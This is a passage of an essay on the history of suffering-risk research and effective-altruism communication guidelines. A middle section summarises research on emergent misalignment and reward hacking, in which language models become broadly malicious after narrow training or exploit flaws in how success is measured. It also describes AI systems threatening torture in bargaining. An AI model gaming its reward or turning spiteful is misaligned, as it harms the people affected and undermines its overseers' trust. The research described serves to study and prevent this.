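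His preferred solution is to leave complete human values out of an early AI. Such an AI would do limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would not contain the information needed to work out what people consider worse than death, so flipping a sign could not make it pursue those outcomes. If people label examples for the AI to learn from, they should give the same label, "bad", to death and to everything worse.

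Yudkowsky doesn't think developers can protect themselves from ordinary extinction in this way. Any AI powerful enough to save the world would, without its internal limits, be powerful enough to destroy it, so all they can do is try hard to avoid mistakes. But they can realistically stay well away from the goals that would produce the worst outcomes. Most simple goals lead an AI to kill people as a side effect, and only unusual ones lead it to keep them alive in misery.

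Sotala and Gloor adopt the proposal, which requires only a small concession from people who mainly want humanity to survive. They would have to postpone building an AI with full knowledge of human values, which Yudkowsky considers too ambitious for a first attempt anyway. The proposal is harder to apply to current systems than to the ones he imagined in 2017, because large language models learn from human writing that includes detailed descriptions of what people fear most. Developers can still avoid building that knowledge into a model's goals, but they can no longer assume the model lacks it.

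### What both camps can support

Gloor concluded in 2018 that alignment work was "roughly neutral or slightly positive" for downside-focused people if those doing it paid little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they were very concerned about avoiding them. This was an overall judgement rather than a calculation, and he described the effects of alignment work as highly variable.

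He expected the two camps to favour many of the same methods. One is to make AI systems corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. This gives people more time to notice a flaw before it becomes permanent. Another is to have an AI do what a human overseer would approve of after thinking about it for a very long time. He also suggested starting with a limited AI that makes the world more stable and prevents arms races, so that nobody has to define human values in a hurry.

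He was especially positive about AI policy, because developers who race each other are likely to cut corners, which makes both extinction and near misses more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly recommends coordination between AI laboratories and better security within them. Sotala and Gloor also propose research on what suffering is and which algorithms might produce it, as well as a fallback goal, a simple and modest aim that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. The fallback goal would need to be chosen carefully, because if it were to reduce suffering, rival AI systems would have a reason to create suffering to put pressure on the AI.

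Research on bargaining between AI systems addresses that problem. One idea is the surrogate goal, which resembles Yudkowsky's W but is meant only for threats. Suppose a hostile AI threatens to torture simulated people unless a friendly AI hands over some resources, and one such threat in ten ends in torture. The friendly AI's developers could make it care just as much about preventing some harmless event, so that the hostile AI can threaten to cause that event instead. The friendly AI would give in as often and the hostile AI would gain as much as before, but one threat in ten would end in the harmless event, and nobody would suffer. The idea fails if the hostile AI doubts that the friendly AI cares about the harmless event, or if the friendly AI removes the extra goal, as it would remove W.

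Alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide. It isn't sufficient because an aligned AI may follow bad values or attract threats. It isn't necessary because developers may be able to make an AI less prone to destructive conflict even if they can't make it share human goals. Someone who thinks alignment will probably fail can therefore still do useful work on s-risks.

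Gloor made this argument directly to alignment researchers in a 2023 post. He wrote that most people working on s-risks had come to the subject through their moral views, while the most promising ways to reduce those risks required understanding how AI systems are designed and trained. Alignment researchers had that understanding, so he asked those who liked to think about the long-term effects of their work to look for opportunities to reduce s-risks.

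He was frank about the field's weaknesses. He and his colleagues had started with the kinds of problems that would be worst by their values and then looked for ways these might happen, which makes it easy to exaggerate how likely they are. This approach also requires predicting what AI systems will do long after they are built, and there is little evidence that anyone can do this well.

His answer was that agents keep pursuing their goals in many circumstances, so shaping the first powerful AI systems could have lasting effects even if nobody can forecast the future in detail. For example, developers could try to avoid building systems with spiteful or sadistic tendencies, or powerful systems with little to lose. A paperclip maximiser considers an empty universe and a human utopia about equally bad, since neither contains paperclips, so it may take reckless risks when it bargains with humans.

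By 2023 Gloor was less willing to say whether ordinary alignment work was good or bad for someone who wants to reduce suffering. AI companies would try to align their systems whatever altruistic researchers did, so the effect of one more researcher was hard to determine and probably small. He proposed treating alignment work and work on preventing the worst failures as a package, with most people doing the first and some doing the second. This seems right as long as someone can find a way to prevent the worst failures. Otherwise the package contains only ordinary alignment work, and its effect on suffering remains uncertain.

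### Choosing how an AI should fail

The same package could include work that makes an AI more likely to fail by killing everyone than by causing mass suffering. The question of whether this counts as cooperation came up in late November 2018, when the Effective Altruism Foundation, which was behind much of the early s-risk research, announced a fund for reducing the worst s-risks from AI. *Launching the EAF Fund* said that the fund's managers particularly valued work that "ensures comparatively benign outcomes in the case of failure".

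A reader found this worrying and asked whether human extinction was one of the comparatively benign outcomes. The reader quoted Althaus and Gloor's description of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, called that future "a pretty amazing outcome", and asked whether the fund would prefer extinction to it.

One of the managers answered that it would not. He said that he held such a view, but that Jonas Vollmer considered the mostly happy future vastly better. The answer must have come from Gloor or Tomasik, the only other managers. He added that his view would not affect the fund's decisions, because the managers wanted to avoid anything that was slightly good by some plausible moral views and very bad by others. The managers also changed the fund's mission statement, which had described all s-risks as worst cases.

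A later comment in the thread went further. It was almost certainly by Gloor, since its writer quoted a passage from Gloor's 2018 essay as his own. In that passage, Gloor wrote that if a future is wonderful apart from one problem that makes a small part of the population suffer, nearly everyone can agree to solve that problem, but very few would agree to a solution that also removes all the happiness. He added in the comment that it sometimes feels justified to make s-risks less likely even if this makes extinction more likely. He reserved this for futures that are "uncontroversially terrible" and futures that account for most of what downside-focused people fear. He doubted that a future with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one fit either description.

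The exception for uncontroversially terrible futures is easy to defend. Sotala and Gloor point out that classical utilitarians would also want to avoid a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. People in both camps would choose extinction over a universe of torture. The exception for what downside-focused people fear most is much less cooperative, because only one side decides what it covers. A future could contain most of the suffering Gloor expected and still contain more happiness than suffering, and upside-focused people would object to replacing that future with extinction.

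An example with two designs for an AI shows where the disagreement begins.

| Outcome | Ambitious design | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 52% | 50% |
| Everyone dies | 47% | 50% |
| Mass suffering | 1% | 0% |

Let a good future be worth 1 and the death of everyone 0, and let m be how bad mass suffering is on the same scale. The ambitious design is worth 0.52 − 0.01m and the cautious one 0.50, so the cautious design is better if m is greater than 2. Someone who thinks mass suffering is as bad as a good future is good (m = 1) will choose the ambitious design, and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad (m = 10) will choose the cautious one.

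If both designs had a 50% chance of success, everybody who considers mass suffering worse than extinction would choose the cautious one. Even with m at 1, people should be willing to give up as much as one percentage point in the chance of success for it. It is therefore cooperative to prefer a design that fails towards extinction when this barely lowers the chance of success, if at all, and both sides consider the failure it replaces worse than extinction. Beyond that point, one side gains and the other loses, and the side that gains should at least ask first. A researcher who secretly chose the cautious design while colleagues believed they were maximising the chance of success would be cheating them.

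The two points of difference are also not fixed. Research that reduces the sacrifices caution requires could turn this conflict into agreement, and Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. Gloor added in his comment that people who want a large and happy future face the same kind of choice in reverse. In 2023 he compared them to parents who want many children and therefore have a duty to take reasonable precautions against any of them being unhappy. On that view, upside-focused people should make some sacrifice to prevent the worst failures even if nobody offers anything in return.

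Extinction is also not a particularly good failure from a suffering-focused perspective. The AI that killed everyone could still build workers and simulations that suffer across the galaxies, which the table ignores by giving the outcome a value of 0. An AI that fails by stopping, and leaves humans in control, would be much better for both camps. Corrigibility and modest fallback goals are meant to produce this kind of failure, which makes the choice between extinction and mass suffering less common than one would expect from the argument about it.

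### Short timelines and recent research

In 2018, Gloor expected a lot of overlap between the two camps' favourite approaches "at least as long as" AI safety researchers did not feel strong pressure from short timelines (the belief that superintelligence is only a few years away). Under such pressure, he thought the differences might become more pronounced.

This is because the two sides would stop at different points. Everybody wants to rule out the most obvious ways for an AI to cause mass suffering. After that, an upside-focused researcher would probably move on, while a downside-focused one would find it just as important to make a very small probability extremely small. With enough time, researchers can meet both goals. In the example of the two designs, another decade of work might give the cautious design the same chance of success as the ambitious one. If a company has to choose between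 them next year, one side has to accept either the two-point loss or the 1% risk.

Recent research has brought the two groups closer together in at least one area. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its experimental work now concentrates on the personas of language models, the characters a model can take on. Its researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to become malicious in general after training on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They also found it after training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measure success. In another case, it appeared even though the training examples showed no bad behaviour.

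These findings are a practical counterpart to Yudkowsky's minus sign. Most worries about AI concern systems indifferent to people, but a malicious system might hurt them on purpose, and fairly small changes in training can evidently move a model in that direction. However, a chatbot that makes hostile remarks is far from a superintelligence that maximises suffering, and nobody has shown that one would develop into the other.

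The center's researchers also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to behave that way when told to rather than as part of its character. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic, a leading AI company, found that this prevents reward hacking from making a model more broadly misaligned. OpenAI and Anthropic have done further research on emergent misalignment. S-risk researchers and AI companies are thus working on the same problem with the same methods, as Gloor had asked in 2023.

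Another of the center's projects, not yet published, is closer to its older concern with conflict. It tests whether AI systems become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. In such games, hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself. The danger is that a system might keep trying to hurt the other side even when both could gain. No threat or promise can sustain cooperation between parties who count every gain for the other as a full loss to themselves, as with Tomasik's two text-editor clubs.

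The center's remaining work has less in common with what most AI safety researchers do. It wants AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements, such as surrogate goals, when they bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have ended. The center has begun drafting policies on this for AI companies and plans to turn them into concrete requests in 2026. It is also preparing advice on preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade, the kind of cooperation without contact that Oesterheld described.

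A large part of the center's research concerns how such measures could backfire. It has studied cases in which promoting safe Pareto improvements would make AI systems less likely to use them, and it is trying to determine when its proposals and its research on personas would be safe to implement. Much of this work is not public. Such caution takes time, so short timelines would constrain it more than they would constrain research that companies already want.

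None of the center's plans for 2026 involve campaigning for a pause in AI development, although by Gloor's reasoning more time would help both camps. Its priorities otherwise give little support to his forecast, since it intends to work more with other AI safety researchers. But they come from a fundraising document, where the center has good reason to emphasise results that others have taken up. They also don't show what would happen if a company facing a deadline had to choose between a better chance of success and a smaller chance of the worst outcome, which is the situation Gloor worried about.

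## The paired guidelines and the Open Philanthropy grant, 2019

The announcement of the EAF Fund in November 2018 led a reader to wonder whether its managers would prefer human extinction to a mostly happy future. About four months later, staff at EAF and its research arm, FRI, began writing guidelines on how suffering-focused authors should discuss such questions in public. Nick Beckstead, who had argued in his thesis for the overwhelming importance of the far future, wrote a matching set for authors who mainly want humanity to survive. He was then the program officer for effective altruism at Open Philanthropy, which awarded EAF $1,000,000 in July 2019.

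*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) dates its first version to March 2019 and its published text to 10 September. Knutsson, who saw and criticised a version in July, thinks EAF may have softened the language afterwards. Beckstead last revised *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) on 3 July. The two documents link to each other. Both were private at first, and anyone who wanted to share one had to ask permission.

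### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

Vollmer and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of people who hold a particular combination of beliefs, which they abbreviate as NNT:

1. **Negative future.** On its current course, human civilisation will probably bring about more bad than good.
2. **Naive consequentialist unilateralism.** A person should always maximise expected value as she sees it, even if this breaks common-sense rules and goes against the values of most other people.
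3. **Taking ideas seriously.** People should take their own stated beliefs and goals at face value and look for inventive, unusual ways to act on them.

A person who holds only the first belief might campaign for better institutions. If she also holds the other two, she may reason like Smart's ruler, or at least try to obstruct work to prevent extinction. The authors think the combination greatly increases the risk of harm, though they don't claim it always leads to harm, since a person's other beliefs matter too.

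One of those other beliefs concerns whether causing extinction would work. The authors think any attempt would very likely fail or backfire, and that this would plausibly increase suffering. By their account, someone who held all three beliefs and judged the facts correctly would not try. The danger comes from people who misjudge the facts, and it grows with the number of people who might act. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a drastic act would do good, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse, and both sets of guidelines recommend his paper on it.

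EAF treated the three beliefs differently. It didn't want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which it considered central to effective altruism. It decided to keep arguing against naive unilateralism, but expected some people to hold that belief anyway. It therefore also decided to advocate less for the belief in a negative future, which its own writings might spread.

The choice is less obvious than it looks. Suppose that an author has 1,000 readers, of whom 20% believe in a negative future, 5% are naive unilateralists and 50% take ideas seriously. If the beliefs are unrelated, the number who hold all three is

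1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5

A new essay that raises the first share to 30% raises this number to 7.5. But if the essay also argues well against acting alone and lowers the second share to 3%, the number falls to 4.5, which is lower than it would be without the essay. This suggests that a pessimistic essay can be safe if it also makes a good case for cooperation. The main reason to doubt this is that many people will only hear about the essay from others, who may repeat the pessimism and leave out the case for cooperation. EAF asks writers to consider this "telephone game" effect.

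The first belief, that the future contains more bad than good, also depends on how one weighs happiness against suffering, so someone with an optimistic forecast can still hold it. Vollmer and colleagues say, without citing a survey, that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds. If they are right, few of these researchers had a pessimistic forecast to withhold, and the guidelines mainly restrained them from presenting a moral judgment.

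### What EAF asked of suffering-focused authors

The guidelines apply to all public communication, including personal blogs, social media, talks, meetups, books and scholarly publications. EAF encouraged authors to follow the spirit rather than the letter and did not claim to speak for everyone with suffering-focused views. But Knutsson understood from a conversation with Torges that the guidelines were binding on people EAF or FRI employed or funded.

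Vollmer and colleagues first ask writers to make it as unlikely as possible that a reader will contemplate causing extinction or disrupting efforts to prevent it. They consider a text particularly risky if it presents such acts as praiseworthy, draws attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggests specific methods. This passage links to an essay by Metzinger on a benevolent AI that opposes creating new lives, Knutsson's paper on the world-destruction argument, and a paper by Bostrom on information hazards. The first two are probably meant as examples of risky content, though the passage doesn't comment on them. Vollmer and colleagues ask writers to reconsider publishing a text if ideas of this kind are at its core, and to look for ways to make readers less likely to infer such ideas if the text might merely suggest them.

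More generally, EAF's guidelines recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". The word "overall" is important because it lets an author describe how a conflict between AI systems might cause vast suffering, as long as she doesn't add that the future as a whole is likely to be bad. The summary at the top of the document omits the word and recommends discussing practical measures "instead of saying how the future could be bad". Taken literally, this would rule out describing any s-risk, which can't be what an organisation devoted to s-risks wanted. But someone who read only the summary could easily have thought that EAF was asking authors to leave out much more than the longer version does.

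The authors argue that practical writing would do about as much good with less risk, because many articles on the theoretical questions already existed. They also suggest circulating sensitive texts privately among researchers, and say that EAF had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way. They don't discuss how private circulation prevents critics outside the group from finding mistakes.

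The second request is that authors who still want to write about fundamental questions "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against their position and, where appropriate, mentioning that many effective altruists accept those arguments. For questions about values, the suggested references include Beckstead's thesis, a paper by the philosopher Theron Pummer on why nonexistence is worse than a good life, and a Facebook comment by the researcher Carl Shulman. For questions about facts, they include an essay by Christiano on why the future might be good and one by Shulman on whether pleasure and pain take equal amounts of energy to produce. Authors can choose other sources, since some of these may not suit academic writing. They might also stress moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one doesn't know which moral view is right.

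When discussing near-term suffering, EAF suggests appealing to quality of life, or to the fact that everybody agrees suffering is bad, instead of explicitly mentioning suffering-focused views. This is sensible advice for a campaign against factory farming, a cause that people of almost any moral view can agree on, but it would be odd to follow it in a philosophy paper about whether suffering matters more than happiness.

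The third request is to promote cooperation and compromise. The recommended reading includes Tomasik's essays on compromise, Ord's paper on moral trade and Oesterheld's on superrationality. Authors should also consider acknowledging that reducing extinction risk and ensuring a flourishing future are other ways to improve the long-term future. EAF hoped that people with those priorities would then write more about reducing s-risks.

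Finally, EAF asked authors to use graphic descriptions of suffering or dystopian futures only where these are integral to their point, and to add context and caveats. It worried that such descriptions might lead to rash, emotional decisions and make particular disasters seem more likely than they are, but accepted that graphic descriptions can be important for showing how bad an experience is. This request has the best support from the rest of the s-risk literature, whose authors consider the worst scenarios unlikely.

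A checklist turns the requests into steps. Before writing, an author should ask whether a practical article would achieve most of the same good, and whether the new text adds enough to existing ones to justify its risks. She might also co-write it with someone who disagrees. Before publishing, she should imagine her "least sophisticated reader" and ask whether that person could come away more pessimistic about the future than she is. She can also ask people with other views for comments, or consult Vollmer or Gloor.

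Vollmer and colleagues write that authors need not endorse the opposing views they mention, and that honesty should take priority when they can't reconcile it with cooperation. This rule protects authors from having to say anything false, but it protects them much less from pressure to stay silent. Someone who believes that the future is bad overall can leave that belief out and still comply with both honesty and the guidelines.

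### The benefits EAF expected

EAF bases its case on three benefits. The first is avoiding harm as judged by other people's values. People with the NNT beliefs might impede the work of those who want a very good future, so spreading those beliefs is uncooperative. A footnote adds that EAF takes no position on whether moral advocacy in general is uncooperative, the question that had divided Christiano and Baumann.

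The second is to avoid harming their own cause. An attack by someone associated with suffering-focused ethics would probably increase suffering, and the mistrust it caused could exclude s-risk researchers from work on AI alignment. Recruiting talented people and attracting large donors would become much harder. The authors write that any future work would be impossible if the public came to despise the group.

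The third benefit is practical collaboration with other effective altruists. Vollmer and colleagues expected regular research retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers. They also thought careful communication was one of the most cost-effective ways to help people who want a flourishing future.

The second benefit alone may justify much of this. According to the guidelines, many of the recommendations would be worth following even if nobody offered anything in return. This makes the commitment more credible, because EAF would have had little reason to break it, but it also makes the concession weaker. Ord's problem of counterfactual trust arises whenever one party to a trade offers something it would have done anyway.

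### What Beckstead asked of authors focused on existential risk

Beckstead wrote mainly for effective altruism organisations that publish on longtermism and existential risk. He asked them to highlight points that matter to suffering-focused readers, even if the writers consider those points secondary.

The first such point is that a future without extinction may still be very bad, and even contain "significant tragedy/suffering". Possible causes he lists include flawed cultures whose influence persists, some failures of AI alignment, conflict involving AI systems, and a single world power that follows bad principles. He suggests that authors consider mentioning ways to improve the future other than preventing extinction, such as solving the alignment problem, preventing AI arms races and making culture more inclusive and reflective. He also says they should avoid implying that longtermism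 is only about extinction, or that a surviving civilisation will inevitably do well, unless they are deliberately arguing for it.

He also asks authors to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might dispute. One example is that it is much better for many flourishing generations to exist than for none to exist, which a person who accepts the Asymmetry would deny. Another is that future lives will have positive welfare on average. The 2021 paper by Greaves and MacAskill states this second assumption openly, which shows that his request is easy to meet.

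A third request is to mention ideas for reducing astronomical harms, such as approaches to alignment designed to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Beckstead put this in bold because it was especially important to EAF, but he also attached conditions that made it the easiest request for authors to decline. He asked them to do it only if they were comfortable with it, thought it might help, had an audience open to unusual ideas, and also followed EAF's guidelines.

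Under the remaining requests, authors should draw attention to moral uncertainty, moral trade and the unilateralist's curse, because discussions of cosmic stakes can encourage naive consequentialists to cause harm. They should also read about s-risks, starting with four texts that EAF recommended: the 2016 article by Althaus and Gloor, Daniel's 2017 talk, Gloor's 2018 essay on priorities, and the paper by Sotala and Gloor. Anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism should consider asking someone who knows the s-risk perspective, such as Vollmer or Gloor, for comments.

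Like EAF, Beckstead puts truth ahead of cooperation. He says authors should not treat an idea as more plausible than they think it is, give space to hypotheses too implausible to discuss, cite work that doesn't deserve it, or support proposals they find unpromising. If they go out of their way to discuss something, they can explain why.

#### The endorsers

Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: Open Philanthropy, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality (which runs workshops on reasoning) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman endorsed them as individuals.

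Vollmer and colleagues name two more organisations that Beckstead wanted to encourage: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Neither is on his list of endorsers, although Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute. In a message that Knutsson quotes, Torges mentions the Global Priorities Institute's "reservations" and compares them to Knutsson's discomfort, as an academic, with endorsing such guidelines. EAF lists no endorsers in its own document and mentions only "input and feedback" from community members and several organisations.

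### The two sets of requests compared

| Subject | EAF, to suffering-focused authors | Beckstead, to authors focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bad futures | Write about practical remedies and leave out how bad the future could be overall | Acknowledge that a future without extinction could be very bad |
| Extinction | Don't lead readers to contemplate causing it | Don't imply that preventing it is all that matters |
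| Disagreement | Include the best opposing arguments and mention how widely effective altruists accept them | State the assumptions that suffering-focused readers may dispute |
| The other side's work | Acknowledge the value of preventing extinction and securing a flourishing future | Mention ways to reduce astronomical harms, if the conditions are met |
| Extremism | Promote cooperation and moral trade | Promote moral uncertainty and moral trade |
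| Vivid descriptions | Use them sparingly and add context | No equivalent request |
| Conflicts with truth | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

The first row looks strange because the guidelines ask the people most worried about terrible futures to say less about them and everyone else to say more. One explanation is that readers tend to draw different conclusions depending on who is writing. If an author who clearly wants humanity to survive says that survival is not enough, readers will probably conclude that people should also improve the future. If an author who believes that suffering outweighs almost everything makes the same point, readers might conclude that survival is undesirable.

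EAF nonetheless asks for more in several rows. Beckstead asks authors to state an assumption, which takes one sentence and leaves the reader to judge it, while EAF asks suffering-focused authors to also present arguments against their own view and say that many of their colleagues accept them. Beckstead's guidelines do not include saying less about how good the future could be, or toning down vivid descriptions of it. Yet a naive unilateralist who believes that an astronomically good future is at stake could also justify violence, for example against somebody she thinks is endangering that future. Beckstead recognises the general danger and recommends readings against it, but his remedy does not address the optimistic belief.

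EAF could accept unequal requests because the two sides had very different audiences. In another message quoted by Knutsson, Torges admitted that EAF would do less than before to promote concern about s-risks and pessimism about the future. He expected the overall discussion to improve anyway, because writers with many more readers would take EAF's perspective into account. A few paragraphs in a popular introduction to longtermism might bring more people to s-risk research than a dozen essays on EAF's own website. This is a good argument for someone who mainly wants more people working on s-risks, but a weaker one for someone who wants more people to accept suffering-focused ethics, because Beckstead mostly asks authors to discuss risks and assumptions and doesn't ask them to present the moral arguments.

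### The shared ban on violence

Both documents also ban violence, in almost identical words. They begin with "common sense ethics", which forbids acts almost everyone considers wrong, including violence and certain forms of deception, promise-breaking and harassment. They leave open why these acts are wrong, so people with different moral theories can accept the ban. They then "draw a bright line" around violations that are straightforward, severe and violent. People who commit or advocate such acts are unwelcome in the effective altruism community, even if someone argues that the acts would reduce existential risk or s-risks.

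Beckstead worked through six cases to show where the line falls, and EAF reproduced them and credited him. As a simple test of whether a violent act violates common sense ethics, he suggested asking whether one would expect it to be illegal.

| Case | Widely seen as wrong? | Violent? | Severe? | Illegal? | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
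| Stealing an unattended laptop for the same purpose | Yes | No | Arguably | Yes | No |
| A charity director lying to donors to help the charity | Yes | No | Arguably | Possibly | No |
| Shoving someone at a conference to stop an interruption | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Painful experiments on mice to find drugs for chronic pain | No | Arguably | Arguably | No | No |
| An activist rescuing hens severely injures a guard in self-defence | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because the case isn't straightforward |

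The ban is deliberately narrow. Both documents say that many of the acts it doesn't cover are also wrong and that the community should heavily discourage them. A narrow rule is easier to apply, and people who disagree about laboratory animals or break-ins at factory farms can all accept it.

The ban doesn't cover everything EAF feared. Someone who deleted an asteroid survey's data to keep it from warning humanity would be disrupting work against extinction without violence, so the ban wouldn't apply. Only EAF's first request, which is about what authors write, deals with that kind of sabotage. None of the six cases involves extinction either, though killing everyone would clearly be forbidden.

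The reporting rules differ slightly. Vollmer and colleagues ask people to report advocates or perpetrators of such violence to Vollmer, while Beckstead directs reports to Claire Zabel at Open Philanthropy or Julia Wise at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both also want to hear about anyone seriously considering or discussing such an act. Neither proposes to exclude people for discussion alone, but the prospect of a report could still intimidate someone who wants to talk through a disturbing argument. EAF promised to respect the confidentiality of reasonable people who came to it, and said it knew of no actual instance of wrongful aggression.

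### The grant

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for supporting EAF on a grant page titled *Effective Altruism Foundation*. The grant was $1,000,000 over two years for some of EAF's research and general operations. Beckstead and Zabel were the grant investigators, the staff members responsible for assessing it. EAF's staff reviewed the page before publication.

The grant announcement is unusually frank. Open Philanthropy shared the value of preventing suffering, but it thought that speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully, and could be counterproductive otherwise". For this reason, it had "felt ambivalent about EAF’s work to date", although it felt unambiguously positive about some of EAF's projects. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, published a shorter notice that leaves out the ambivalence.

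Both organisations say a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees in the field to take "approaches to longtermism with greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community and did not claim that s-risks deserved more money than other problems. The stated purpose was at least as much about how the two camps dealt with each other as about what EAF would discover.

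The grant was large for EAF. Spread evenly over two years, it came to $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's $994,000 budget for 2020. The grant page doesn't mention either set of guidelines. But in its review of 2019, EAF wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. Knutsson publicly questioned whether the money had depended on the guidelines.

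## The dispute over the guidelines, 2019 to 2020

Simon Knutsson, a suffering-focused philosopher who wrote the paper on the world-destruction objection, made the first public attack on the agreement between EAF and Beckstead. He had worked as a researcher at FRI, and in mid-2019 he was a doctoral student at Stockholm University and still appeared on FRI's website. That October, he published an essay accusing people in effective altruism of using money and private arrangements to influence which moral views others write about.

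He had started the essay in 2017, before the guidelines existed. In 2018 he showed a very different draft to some of those it criticised, including the four people who wrote EAF's guidelines, so they probably expected him to be a difficult reader.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Staff at EAF and FRI write the first version of their guidelines |
| 3 July | Beckstead makes the last revision to his |
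| 18 July | Stefan Torges of EAF sends Knutsson both documents |
| July, day unknown | Open Philanthropy awards EAF $1,000,000 |
| 26 July | Torges asks Knutsson about the title and abstract of his paper |
| 29 July | Knutsson proposes that FRI remove him from its website, which it later does |
| 10 September | EAF revises its guidelines |
| 16 October | Knutsson publishes his essay |
| 31 October to 8 November | Knutsson sends questions to Open Philanthropy and EAF, and both decline to answer them |
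| December | EAF publishes both sets of guidelines |

### Knutsson's charges

The best-documented charge is that the two organisations coordinated in private. Knutsson quotes the message that came with the documents, in which Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and mentioned early results, namely EAF's input on important material by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. EAF later confirmed that it had developed the guidelines with Beckstead. Knutsson objects that the public knew nothing of this, although Open Philanthropy called openness "a core value" and EAF said it "strives for full transparency".

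He has less evidence about who wrote what. He gathered from a conversation that Beckstead was involved in the request not to promote the belief in a negative future. This is plausible because they worked together, but neither EAF nor Beckstead has said who proposed the passage.

His second charge is that the guidelines put pressure on scholarship. The text partly supports him, since it covers scholarly publications and suggests works to cite. Knutsson points out that five of the suggested authors (Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman) had written or endorsed the other document. Beckstead also recommends texts by the other side, but he asks authors to familiarise themselves with those texts, whereas EAF asks authors to consider citing the ones it suggests. Academics care about that difference because citations help careers. Knutsson suspects that the July version was more strongly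 worded and may have told authors to "strongly consider" certain texts, but he no longer had access to it and EAF would not show it to him again.

Knutsson told Torges that a philosophy professor had announced a seminar defending the view that one can reasonably believe extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor, which added to Knutsson's concern. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said. He would not have minded a warning about extremists, but he feared that EAF would press authors defending such views to change their work or keep quiet. He has no evidence that it did.

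In the other incident, somebody posted a question online on 6 September about how utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments, and quoted Knutsson's paper. Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken to the person who posted it shortly beforehand, and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Knutsson sees this as a willingness to suppress discussion of an argument against Beckstead's kind of moral view. But the replacement argument is the part of Knutsson's paper that is awkward for classical utilitarians, and Vollmer apparently did not object to discussing it. His remark fits EAF's stated worry about drawing attention to the option of destroying the world better than a wish to protect Beckstead's philosophy.

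The third charge concerns the paper itself. Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing its title or abstract and offered to help. Knutsson replied that he reacted negatively to the question and that the paper was already with the typesetters, and Torges did not pursue it. Someone else had also suggested a change after the journal accepted the paper, which didn't particularly bother Knutsson. Torges's question troubled him because Torges's organisation, EAF, had just made an agreement with a grant investigator, Beckstead, who, he believes, would have liked the paper changed or not published at all. Torges's question is documented, but Knutsson is guessing at what Beckstead wanted. EAF had its own reason to dislike the title, since its guidelines warned against making that option prominent.

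On the same day, Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson did not feel comfortable endorsing the guidelines. Knutsson presumes "Nick" was Beckstead and wonders why he would care about the opinion of a doctoral student in Stockholm. Beckstead may have wanted to know how much support EAF could deliver in return for his own efforts.

The fourth charge, about money, is the most serious and the least documented. Knutsson writes that someone told him he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines, but he gives neither the exact words nor the speaker's name. EAF ran its own fund for s-risk research, and Knutsson understood that the people it funded had to follow its guidelines, so the speaker may only have been explaining that rule. Even so, this condition would have linked funding to what a university employee published. He also gathered from a conversation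 with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made its grant without the guidelines. Because of this and the timing, he asks whether the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views.

Finally, Beckstead wrote one of the two documents and was also one of the two investigators named on Open Philanthropy's grant page. Nobody disputes either fact, and a program officer might reasonably do both if he thinks a grantee's work is valuable but badly communicated. Knutsson finds the overlap suspicious because Beckstead's thesis defends nearly the opposite of the belief that EAF agreed to promote less, and EAF's guidelines suggest citing that thesis.

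He also doubts that fear of violence was the whole motive. He argues that Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had done much to promote consequentialist ideas, which critics have long said can justify killing. If they were concerned about violence in general, he thinks, they should have worried more about their own writings. He has a point, since nobody asked the optimists to say less about how good the future could be. But Beckstead's guidelines warn against naive consequentialism and ban violence in the same terms as EAF's. The four men could also have feared one kind of fanatic more than another without using that fear as a pretext.

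Knutsson does not claim to have conclusive evidence for everything, and he does not accuse anyone at EAF of malicious intentions. He calls Torges "a nice guy" who wants to help those who suffer. He admits that he did not ask the people he criticised for comment before publishing, partly out of concern for his own safety. He was not afraid of anyone he names, but he thought that somebody who cared enormously about a good far future might see him as an obstacle. EAF had a similar fear of a stranger who takes the opposite moral theory too literally.

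### The replies

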